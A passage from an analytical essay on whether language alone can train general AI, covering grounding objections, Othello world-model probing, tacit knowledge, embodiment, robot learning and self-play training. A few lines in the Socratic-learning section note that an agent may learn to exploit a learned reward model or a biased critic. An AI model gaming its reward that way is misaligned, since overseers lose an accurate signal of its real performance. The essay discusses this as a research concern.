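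The systems Rothschild compares differ in much more than whether they learned from language, including their size, design and funding. His comparison gives good reason to think that language is unusually effective training material, but less reason to think that it is enough on its own. He also notes that GPT-4's abilities probably don't come from next-word prediction alone.

### The grounding objections

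In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could come to mean anything. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more symbols. On his view, symbols acquire meaning through sensory connections to the things they stand for, so the words of a system trained only on text would mean nothing to it.

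Chalmers replies that other people can supply the connection, as they do for the reader who has never met Obama. Another reply doesn't require settling what meaning is. The language-sufficiency claim is about what a system can do, and a system that designed a better AI would matter just as much if its words meant nothing to it. So Harnad's problem counts against the claim only if a lack of grounding makes the system worse at something.

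The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, but then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't work out a useful answer, because it knows which words tend to follow which but has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

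Unlike the octopus, which has read only two people's messages, a language model is trained on hunting manuals, survival guides and many stories about bears. It may answer the islander well, but perhaps only because others have written about similar emergencies. The thought experiment still applies to situations that nobody has described, where the model would have to work out what happens.

*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes two kinds of knowledge. The first is a model of the world that an agent learns through its own perception and movement and uses to predict and plan. The second is structured knowledge of things and their relations that isn't tied to any one agent's experience. On the view it reports, language models acquire the second kind from text, as a collective abstraction of many people's models. Whether that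 abstraction is enough to deal with a new kind of emergency is an empirical question.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, thinks text doesn't carry enough of the world for a machine to learn to think. In 2022, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that language models have no body or lasting world to be aware of, and that "their common-sense is skin deep". In September 2026, he still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. His own design for an intelligent machine gives a major role to a component that predicts how the world will change. His objection holds only if general intelligence needs such a component and training on text can't build a good enough one.

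LeCun and Rothschild agree that generative prediction works only for text and other "discrete modalities", meaning data made of separate symbols. LeCun wrote this in 2024 lecture slides, which Rothschild cites. Rothschild thinks it shows how much language helps, while LeCun takes it as a reason to find another way of learning from video. The best reply to LeCun is that no system trained without language has yet shown comparable general reasoning. Hubinger's version of the claim excludes fine motor control, so a model that couldn't steer a hand wouldn't refute it. A model that misjudged physical situations described in words would be a more serious problem for it.

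### A board inside the network

Researchers have looked for world models inside networks that learned only by predicting sequences. *MetaOthello* (2026) separates two meanings of the term. In reinforcement learning, a world model explicitly predicts what will happen next. In interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, it is a representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. A network might represent where all the pieces are on a game board without being able to use that representation to plan.

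The standard test case is Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares in a vocabulary of 60 "words". The training data included neither the rules nor any description of the board. In games the network hadn't seen, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it.

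To test whether the network represented the board, the researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that try to identify a fact from the network's internal activations, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for probes of the same design on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, which suggests that it was using the representation.

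These probes had to be nonlinear, which left open how much of the board state they were computing themselves instead of reading from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler representation. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and a linear probe works with those labels. Simple vector arithmetic on this representation can control the network's moves.

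Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They also matched the internal representations of different models without using paired examples, and report up to 99% accuracy. They present this as a counterexample to Harnad and to Bender and Koller, because the models identify board positions without seeing a board. But the matched models all learned from lists of moves. Their agreement is good evidence that they found the same structure, and weaker evidence that any of them has connected it to something outside the lists.

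In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, every model trained on the full set of random games made an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello. With the full set of championship games, the error rate for a single move was 5.6% for a GPT-2 trained from scratch and 13.6% for one that had first been trained on text.

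### Good predictions from a bad map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a limited version of the prediction argument. If a world has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, a model that identifies exactly the right set of possible next steps after every valid sequence has recovered that world's entire structure.

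Getting the next step nearly right guarantees much less. Their example is a grid with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players take turns dropping discs until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the state of the board. Yet its move is legal in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

The researchers then trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks' top predictions were legal turns almost 100% of the time, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. These networks had learned the map by the standards of the first Othello study.

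A stricter test checked whether a network allowed the same continuations for taxis that had reached the same intersection by different routes and had the same destination, as it should. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random journeys scored 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the second network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Random slips don't explain these flaws, because a map reconstructed from correct directions with errors added at the same rate was much more accurate.

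The faults made the network trained on shortest routes bad at handling detours. When detours were forced at only 1% of turns, it completed about two thirds of its journeys, and at 10% it completed fewer than one in ten. The network trained on random journeys still completed most of them with detours at half the turns. The pattern was similar in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed the stricter tests and the one trained on championship games did badly. If this carries over to prose, it is a problem for the narrow claim, which counts only natural-language text. People write with a purpose and leave out what they consider obvious or pointless, so their writing is probably more like the shortest routes than the random journeys.

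Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three didn't include distance. A comparison method that had the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law, so the task was possible.

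The same study suggests how a network can predict well without the right model. When the researchers trained Othello networks to output the board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still implied the correct set of legal moves. They had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, which was all the original training required.

These results count against the idea that accurate prediction always produces an accurate world model. They are weaker evidence about models trained on text, because none of these networks learned from prose. Unlike the planetary network, a text-trained model doesn't have to discover gravity from coordinates, because textbooks state the law, give examples and explain when it applies. This is Rothschild's point about ready-made abstractions. The hard part for such a model is using the law correctly in new cases.

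Evidence from language models is also mixed. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" imply the same seating, so any further statement should fit both or neither. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but it scored only 0.21 on the test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

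GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models reason much better, but recent work still finds gaps. *World Agent* (2026) tested whether eight models could keep a simulated world running by turning events in a story into correct changes to the world and carrying their consequences forward. Scores fell steadily as the world came with less ready-made structure, and every model did worst at checking causal relations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews earlier studies and similarly finds that language models can represent game states and geographical coordinates but are fragile when a problem requires several causal steps or its structure changes. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models which predict future states in words become much less accurate the further ahead they predict.

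The Othello results suggest that Bender and Koller's strongest conclusion is wrong, because they show that a network trained only on sequences can learn usable structure that nobody described to it. But the prediction argument supports expecting a complete and coherent model only in the limit, and the networks that researchers have examined fall well short of it.

### Text with and without pictures

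If text leaves out something important about the physical world, adding pictures should help even with questions asked and answered in words. Chalmers looks for this effect and finds little. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image training on standardised exams, including law exams. The two versions usually scored the same or nearly the same, and the small advantages of the image version may have come from facts in the pictures that the text didn't contain. But image training is unlikely to help with law exams, so this comparison provides little evidence about spatial or physical reasoning.

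Chalmers also cites more relevant work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and others. Models trained on text about colours or directions arranged them internally in nearly the same pattern as models that also learned from images. In such a pattern, orange is nearer to red than to blue, and north is opposite south. Text therefore seems to carry the relations between colours and between directions. Working out whether a sofa will go round a corner takes more than knowing those relations, because it requires combining many spatial facts at once.

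Chalmers predicts that a model trained on text and images should do no better on text tasks than a text-only model, if both receive the same information and are powerful enough. To equalise the information, he suggests writing out the image data as text. But a list of pixel values isn't prose, and a model trained on such lists has received the pictures. His prediction therefore supports the wide claim that text is enough when it can include encoded images, but leaves open the narrow claim that ordinary prose is enough. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), he had already offered models trained on images and bodily control as a more straightforward reply to the grounding objection. That reply doesn't defend the narrow claim either.

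The success of the leading models of 2026 is good evidence that some mixture of text and other training works, but it doesn't show how far prose alone would have got. Their developers also train them on images, on the results of running code, and on people's judgements of their answers. A picture can contain spatial details that nobody would bother to write down. Running a program reveals what it does, which may differ from what anyone has written about it. Human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, which may not be the most likely continuation of a text. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train many of these models on tasks with checkable answers.

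Separating the narrow claim from the wide one would take a controlled experiment. Researchers would train two models of the same design and size, using the same amount of computation, one on prose alone and the other on prose, code, formal notation, images and video. Both would then get the same further training, entirely in words. The researchers would test them on new spatial and physical problems, also in words, such as whether a described pile of objects will topple or what someone on the far side of a room can see. They would repeat the experiment at several model sizes, because a gap between small models might close in larger ones.

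Better performance by the second model wouldn't be enough to refute the narrow claim, since pictures might help only by supplying extra facts. The experiment would need a third model, trained on prose that included careful written descriptions of the same pictures and videos. If the descriptions closed the gap, the narrow claim would survive, because ordinary text would merely have left out some facts that people could have written down. To separate the two claims, the gap would have to persist as the models grew, and images and video would have to close it when written descriptions couldn't at an affordable cost. Even then, the gap's importance would depend on which tasks it affected. A persistent weakness at judging colours would hardly affect a system whose job is to design its successor, but a weakness at following causes through several steps could affect almost everything it did.

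## Skills and facts that cannot be learned from words

A written description can replace a picture only if someone can write it. Text may lack something for three reasons. People have skills they can't explain, such as keeping a bicycle upright. Some facts have not been recorded yet, such as the strength of an alloy no one has made. And some information comes only from acting and seeing what happens, as when a robot finds out how hard it can grip a particular paper cup. Once someone has tested the alloy, a sentence is enough to pass on the result, but written instructions help a beginner cyclist much less, and the robot still has to grip the cup to find its limit.

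### Riding a bicycle

A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but usually can't explain how she does it, and may even have a wrong theory about it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made this point in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) and called this kind of knowledge tacit. On his account, the cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular movements without attending to them. If she concentrates on the movements, she rides worse.

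Polanyi argued that scientists' ability to identify some of a cyclist's movements doesn't undermine his view, because people could ride before any such study, and practising the movements separately doesn't teach anyone to coordinate them. He also argued that when teachers pass on skills partly in words, their instructions work only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and in doing so discovers something the teacher couldn't say.

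Elsewhere he gave a formula for staying upright, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on later work about the subject, quotes. A cyclist who tips by an angle α should steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius r follows the rule

r ∝ v² / α

where v is the speed. At twice the speed the curve should be four times as wide, and at twice the tilt it should be half as wide. Nobody can ride by working this out, but the sociologist Harry Collins has suggested that a robot with much faster reactions might. The robot would also have to measure its tilt and know how its motors respond. Still, a sentence that is useless to a human rider may be useful to a machine, so the bicycle is a weaker example against machines than it first appears.

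Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge is tacit for no deep reason, for example because people keep it secret or don't realise someone else needs it. Somatic knowledge, such as how to balance, is in the body. Collective knowledge belongs to a society. According to the summary of his book at Chicago Reference, cycling involves both somatic and collective knowledge, since riding in traffic takes social knowledge as well as balance. Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee how to do this for collective knowledge.

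For a system that learns from text, the order of difficulty may be different. The rules of language are an example of collective knowledge. No one can state them all, but language models have learned to write grammatically because every sentence in their training data is an example of the skill. A writer's tact or sense of a good argument may also leave traces in what she writes, even if she could never explain it, while her balance on a bicycle leaves almost none. The language-sufficiency claim therefore depends on whether a skill shows up in text, rather than on whether anyone can describe it.

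Polanyi extended his account to intellectual skills. Medical students read lists of symptoms, but he thought this knowledge was useless until they learned to apply it at the bedside. A taxonomist also needs years of practice to classify new insects. Photographs might teach a machine much of what the taxonomist knows, so this example counts more against the narrow claim than against the wide one. Images help less with medical percussion, in which a doctor taps the patient's body and interprets the sound and feel.

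### A laser that nobody could build from the literature

In the 1970s, Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new design of gas laser, the TEA laser. American laboratories had already built working versions, and written instructions existed. He found that no scientist succeeded by using written sources alone. Everyone who copied the laser had got some crucial knowledge from personal contact and discussion.

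The length of the electrical lead at the top of the laser affected the lead's inductance, and therefore whether the laser worked, but the early builders didn't necessarily know this. Those who copied a working design used a short lead without knowing why. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this can't be tacit knowledge, because apparently nobody knew it. The objection seems right. The importance of the lead was an unrecorded fact, and "keep the top lead short" is easy to write once someone has discovered it. Collins now says that much of what the builders lacked was relational knowledge, which someone could have told them.

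A machine that had read every paper available at the time might have failed as the scientists did, while one trained on later papers might succeed. A machine with only the earlier papers might also have worked out from general physics that the lead could matter. One study of one device can't show how often that would happen. But papers are most likely to lack facts of this kind in new research, where a system meant to make discoveries would have to work.

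### The ceiling on human data

David Silver, known for the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, accept in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people has given language models a wide range of competent abilities. But they argue that imitation probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the existing data. They also say that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, though they give no measurements for this.

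Human judgement sets a second limit. If an expert scores an agent's proposals before anyone has tried them, the agent can't learn a better strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton want "grounded rewards", which depend on consequences. For a cake recipe, people who have eaten the cake would give the score, instead of a baker who has only read the recipe. People could still set the goal in words. If someone says "improve my fitness", a reward function could combine measurements of their heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

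They argue from history that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. A system that can't do the same, they say, will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". This is too strong as a general rule, because people sometimes make discoveries from old records. Kepler worked out the shape of planetary orbits from Tycho Brahe's recorded observations. But someone had to make those observations, and many scientific questions still lack the observations needed to answer them.

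The best example in Silver and Sutton's essay also shows that feedback doesn't have to be physical. AlphaProof, a program for proving theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. It went beyond the supply of human proofs while still using formal notation, which is part of language in the wide sense. Silver and Sutton therefore have a good argument against relying on imitation alone, but it applies to language only when the feedback has to come from a laboratory, a patient or some other part of the physical world.

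### The case for a body

A robot could practise skills, observe things nobody has recorded and learn from its own actions. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that general intelligence requires something like this. They use "embodiment" to mean engaging with an environment, which can be virtual, through senses and movement.

They think general-purpose robots are probably the most common application behind interest in AGI, so a system that couldn't control one would be much less useful. They also argue that whether a plan works depends on the robot's body. A child-sized robot could take a route through a building where the ceiling is too low, or the floor too weak, for a robot the size of a truck. Finally, they say a sentence gives only one interpretation of a situation. "Pork belly can be eaten" leaves out cooking, hygiene, allergies and religious rules,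 and a list of every exception would be too long to use.

The point about pork belly is weaker against a language model than against a single sentence, because the model's training text includes recipes, food-safety advice and discussions of religious law. The model can learn the exceptions from many places without anyone listing them. Tan and Jaiswal note that any explanation of whether a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually relies on people having eaten similar bananas. Those people needed bodies, but a reader can use their reports.

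The objection about planning is harder to answer. Someone can write down the height of a ceiling, but a planner in an unfamiliar building will also meet obstacles nobody has measured and must recognise which ones matter.

They end with a different argument. Because there is no agreed test for AGI, they expect most discerning researchers to be convinced only by a robot that copes with uncontrolled situations over a long period. That may be true, but a system could have an ability long before it convinced anyone, and its developer could profit from that ability in the meantime.

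### What words contribute to a robot

Robotics is a good place to test these arguments because engineers have spent several years trying to control machines with language models. Many now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into commands for the robot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils. Engineers would like it to pick up a blue one when asked, without new demonstrations. A model that has learned about colours and objects from text and pictures can help with that.

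A robot given instructions in words still has to learn how to move. Each demonstration in *RoboCasa365* (2026), a framework for training robots in simulation, consists of an instruction in words together with images from three cameras, the positions of the robot's base and hand, the state of its gripper, and its actions. *RDGen* (2026) reports in its review of earlier systems that models trained on pictures and text passed on knowledge of what things are, but that broad ability at new tasks also depended on the amount, variety and quality of recorded robot movement. *XPolicyLab* (2026) cites a Xiaomi project that used more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, which is over 11 years of continuous movement. Developers also use first-person video and recordings of human hands, according to *From Foundation to Application* (2026).

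Language can also help a robot learn without demonstrations, by helping to define the reward. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a simulated environment, and had it write 16 candidate reward functions. Reinforcement learning then trained a simulated robot with each usable candidate, and a separate measure from the benchmark scored how well the robot did the task. A program summarised the training statistics in words, and GPT-4 used the summary to revise the best candidate. The researchers ran this for five rounds and repeated the search five times, so each task involved up to 400 reward functions.

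One of the published examples is for a hand that has to turn an object to a target position:

reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin penalty

The rotation term grows as the object nears the target, and the distance term depends on how close the fingertips are to the object. The last term is a penalty that applies only when the object rotates above a certain speed. The code makes this penalty largest just above that speed and smaller as the object spins faster, the reverse of what its name suggests. No one could tell whether the formula works just by reading it, so the method needs the trials.

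GPT-4's rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of the 29 tasks. A simulated five-fingered hand learned to spin a pen rapidly using one of these rewards and a series of progressively harder exercises. *Why We Don't Know Know-How*, in ACM Ubiquity, recounts the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that machines can't match experts because experts can't state the rules they follow, and that even machine learning can't get round this. The pen-spinning hand is evidence against his argument, since it learned a skill that nobody had put into rules. But it doesn't show that words taught the skill. Words helped to produce the reward, and the hand learned the movements by trial and error in a simulator that already contained the physics.

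### Two results from 2026

The robotics company Physical Intelligence released a model called π0.7 in April 2026. *π0.7* (2026) reports testing the model on several kinds of robot, including on tasks that require speed, dexterity and new combinations of skills. The training data came from many robots, people, and attempts by earlier control programs. Physical Intelligence found that simply merging these sources gave poor results, but that the model generalised when each example included more context about what was happening.

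The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains why this helped. Developers could label an attempt as slow or unsuccessful and still learn from it. A second model provided some of the added context as pictures of what the result of the next step should look like. In one test, a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate using skill carried over from other machines, although the company had collected no folding data on that robot.

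The other test was cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. According to Live in the Future's *Physical Intelligence Trained Its Robot on 2 Air Fryer Episodes*, only two training episodes involved an air fryer. In one, a robot pushed the appliance shut, and in the other, a different robot put a plastic bottle inside. Machine Herald (2026), relaying TechCrunch's account of the company's demonstration, reports that success rose from 5% to 95% after about 30 minutes of work on the prompt. These figures are second-hand and cover a single task. If they are right, better wording could make the robot reliable at this task because the robot had already learned from other data how to grasp, place and push things.

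Robots still learn things from physical practice that they don't learn from prompts or demonstrations. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to make an earlier model faster and more successful at real tasks. In March 2026, the company reported a method for precise work that needs a few hours of data. One partner quoted by the company says that newer models have made the partner's robots more reliable, but the partner still employs a team that intervenes remotely.

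Robots can also have the opposite problem, where they perform the movement well but don't follow the instruction. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tests two models on picking up a specified object from among several. It measures how often the robot grasps any object separately from how often it grasps the correct one. As its title indicates, the grasping skill held up better than the link between the words and the object, a difference that an overall success rate would hide.

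### Which first uses need more than words

Hubinger's reply that the first advanced systems won't need fine motor control resembles an objection Tan and Jaiswal consider, that motor control belongs to robotics and not to AGI. They answer that one could remove vision and language from the definition of AGI by the same reasoning, until only abstract planning was left, and that early AI research showed how much such abstractions leave out. The first point is about what counts as AGI, which doesn't affect Hubinger's bet about the tasks developers want done first. The second point matters more, because a system without bodily knowledge might also be worse at planning.

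The robot experiments show that knowledge from text and pictures can improve movement, but they don't test whether learning to move improves reasoning about problems stated in words. A system trained on robots would need that improvement in reasoning to beat a language-trained system at desk work.

Hubinger's reply is strongest for work that people already do at a computer. Programmers and mathematicians mostly read and write, and they can check their results with a program or proof checker. Much AI research is similar, because researchers write code, train a model and look at the measurements. The reply therefore mostly holds for his main example, improving the design of the next AI, unless the improvement depends on manufacturing a new kind of chip. It clearly doesn't cover cooking, nursing or construction.

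Experimental science is harder to classify because it requires manual work, but the system doesn't have to do that work itself. It could send instructions to a technician, and Silver and Sutton imagine agents operating telescopes and laboratory robots through digital interfaces. Suppose the system directs a technician who is building the TEA laser, and she reports that it doesn't fire. The system has to think to ask about the top lead or suggest trying several lengths for it. Her answers are in words, but the information in them comes from the laser. The system's lack of motor skill is therefore a smaller obstacle than its lack of new results. The technician may also see or feel things she doesn't think to report.

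Engineering varies in the same way. Where the physics is well understood, a system can test hundreds of designs in a simulator, as Eureka did with rewards. A new drug still needs trials in people, and Silver and Sutton point out that these take time. They suggest that such delays may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. The delays also affect whether a language-trained system can compete, because a developer who wants to design drugs will need new experimental results as well as the existing literature, and a rival with a larger laboratory will get those results sooner.

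## Whether practice on tasks set in language produces general ability

AlphaProof could learn from more than human proofs because it practised writing its own, which a program checked. If a system could practise every kind of thinking this way, it would matter much less that text records only what people already know. But the practice would have to keep teaching the system something new, and what it learned would have to carry over to tasks it hadn't practised.

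### Socratic learning

Schaul, whose definition of a language game came up earlier, makes an optimistic case for practice in language. He imagines a closed system, which receives no new information from outside once it has started. An agent learns inside the system, and an observer outside judges how well it performs, either by watching it or by testing a copy. Because the system is closed, the observer's verdicts never reach the agent, so it has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic that scores its work.

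Schaul calls this self-improvement if the agent's outputs affect what it later learns from and its performance rises. He calls it Socratic learning when the inputs and outputs are both language, so that the agent can learn directly from what it has written. Socrates sought knowledge by questioning people rather than by observing the world. Schaul asks the reader to imagine what a circle of philosophers might have worked out after debating undisturbed for thousands of years.

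His thesis is that an agent in a closed system can master any ability the observer wants if three conditions hold:

- **Feedback.** The feedback must contain enough information to learn from. It must also agree with the observer's judgement, and go on agreeing as the agent changes.
- **Coverage.** The agent must keep meeting the full range of situations the observer cares about. This is difficult because the agent's own behaviour determines what it meets.
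- **Scale.** The agent needs enough computing power and memory. Schaul sets this condition aside on the grounds that computing power may keep growing.

Good feedback doesn't guarantee broad coverage, or the reverse. Even if a critic always ranks sound legal arguments above unsound ones, an agent that only argues about parking fines won't learn to argue about murder. An agent that practises on the whole of the law, but with a critic that favours Latin phrases, will learn to use Latin phrases. Reinforcement learning can use feedback to correct an agent's behaviour, but Schaul points out that it can't correct the feedback itself.

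The thesis is close to true by definition, because "sufficiently" informative feedback and "broad enough" coverage mean whatever the agent needs to succeed. It is still a useful guide to what can go wrong. It also shows a limit of closed systems, since no critic inside one can judge an answer that depends on an experiment nobody has done.

Mathematics doesn't have this problem, and Schaul takes his example from it. The agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The system also contains a proof checker such as Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a store for lemmas, which are smaller results that help to prove larger ones. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection, but the observer cares only about the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Over time the agent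 learns to break theorems into parts and invent reusable lemmas, so it can prove a growing share of the collection. Eventually, Schaul supposes, it proves the Riemann hypothesis and the observer stops the system. He admits that the example avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because the proof checker supplies the feedback.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives this picture some mathematical support. It treats theorems as points in a network and pairs a prover with a conjecturer, which supplies new theorems to try. If the network is well connected, even a conjecturer that moves through it at random makes the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. But a system could prove many minor theorems without getting any closer to the one the observer wants. A related problem is that conjecturers in real experiments tend to produce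 artificially complex theorems instead of fundamental ones. Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity to steer them away from the artificial ones.

### Many narrow games

No proof checker can judge whether advice is good or a scientific idea is promising. Schaul concludes that none of the usual ways of training language models provides adequate feedback for Socratic learning. The next-word loss is tied to real text, but it doesn't match what people want from a model and can't take the model beyond that text. Human feedback does reflect what people want, but a closed system can't consult people. Developers can train a reward model on people's preferences and include it in the system, but the agent may learn to exploit it.

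He therefore proposes replacing one universal critic with many narrow language games. Someone could write a reliable score for finding a contradiction in a contract, even if nobody can write one for good judgement in general. A "meta-critic" would choose which games the agent plays. It could let the agent play a game for a while and drop the game if it did more harm than good, which may be easier than predicting the effect in advance. No single game would have to match the observer's wishes exactly. The agent could also write new games for itself, since the rules of a language game are code.

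This proposal still has the original feedback problem, the lack of a measure of overall improvement, because the meta-critic needs that measure to decide whether the contract game improved the agent overall. Schaul suggests using a set of test tasks if one is available. That could work for as long as the tasks represent what the observer wants, but the observer can't update them without opening the system.

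Schaul acknowledges most of this. He writes that choosing and creating games has no well-defined feedback of its own, and that it is an open question whether a substitute such as the agent's rate of learning would keep the process broad and aligned. He also thinks it may be very hard to stop the agent's output from drifting or narrowing. He says anyone who builds superhuman AI should keep checking the process and probably intervene in it. The system would then no longer be closed.

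In *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025) are more pessimistic about closed loops. They describe a "data reproduction trap", in which each round of training data has almost the same distribution as the last and the model only recombines what it has already learned. To escape it, they propose continually changing the players' roles, the rewards and the rules, and eventually involving people all over the world. Under their formal definition, a model escapes the trap if its data keeps changing by more than some fixed amount on average. A model that produced a new kind of nonsense in every round would meet this condition. They also say the new material should be instructive, but the system again needs a good critic to judge whether it is.

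### Easy paths and hard paths

Even with perfect scores for every game, practice might make a system excellent at those games and nothing else. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this possibility about training environments in general. He called one view the easy paths hypothesis, under which ordinary training would produce general intelligence in many environments. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, and in most others a system gets stuck with narrow skills.

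Gradient descent may not be able to reach the best possible system for an environment, because each small step has to lower the loss. In an environment that rewards selling insurance, a generally intelligent system might sell the most. But if every small improvement leads towards a better memorised sales script, training will produce the script.

Ngo's main evidence was the history of AI. Researchers used to think that playing chess well would take general intelligence, but then they built programs that play superbly and can't do anything else. The same happened with Go and StarCraft. Human evolution seems to be evidence against this view, since nobody designed our ancestors' environment to produce general intelligence. Ngo thought this evidence was weak, because anyone able to ask the question must come from an environment that produced general intelligence, however rare such environments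 are. He imagined giving other animals as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or using more energy, and letting their brains evolve for a hundred million years. He expected most species to get better at living as they already do without ever reaching advanced mathematics.

One commenter replied that environments weren't holding the field back. The lack of a simulator had never stopped anyone from solving Go, and no single system could yet master the many Atari games researchers already had. Ngo agreed that the claim was much weaker for the present, but said he was mainly thinking about the coming decades. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the computing power.

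Another commenter argued that text makes general ability easier to reach. Our ancestors had to evolve language, and speaking is little use until others can understand, but an AI gets language ready-made. GPT-3 had learned a wide range of human concepts by predicting text, and the commenter thought it was limited by its architecture rather than its environment. Ngo accepted the point about evolution and edited his post, but still found it plausible that training on text alone would level off before producing real reasoning.

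Developers have since built models that reason well, but they added reinforcement learning to the pretraining on text, so neither side has clearly won. The history of chess programs is also a poor guide to these models, because a chess program starts with nothing but the game, whereas a language model already has concepts from every subject people write about. Practice in one subject might improve how it uses concepts from others. Researchers can test this by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another.

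### A model that sets its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model both wrote and solved programming exercises. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would give a stated output, or write the program from a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to check each answer. The researchers started the process with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

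The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The reward for proposing an exercise depends on s, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The proposer's reward is 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, and 0.125 if it succeeds in seven. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds, so the proposer is rewarded most for exercises that are hard but possible.

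This is nearly a closed system in Schaul's sense, since no new problems or text come in during training. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage. The models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code in pretraining.

Zhao and colleagues trained models only on code, then tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with seven billion parameters, rose from 27.5 to 38.4, and that of its coding version rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Comparable models that other teams had trained on human-selected coding problems improved at mathematics by an average of only 0.65 points. Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points across code and mathematics combined.

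Other scores in the same comparison make the gains look smaller. Qwen's developers had already released a version of the general model further trained to follow instructions, which scored 37.0 in mathematics, only 1.4 points below the self-trained one. The best model trained on human-selected mathematics problems scored 45.8. When the researchers used Llama 3.1 instead of Qwen, the mathematics score doubled, but only from 3.4 to 6.8. Practice on code clearly helped with mathematics, though some of the improvement probably came from making better use of what the models had learned in pretraining. Code and mathematics are also closely related.

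### From poker to algebra

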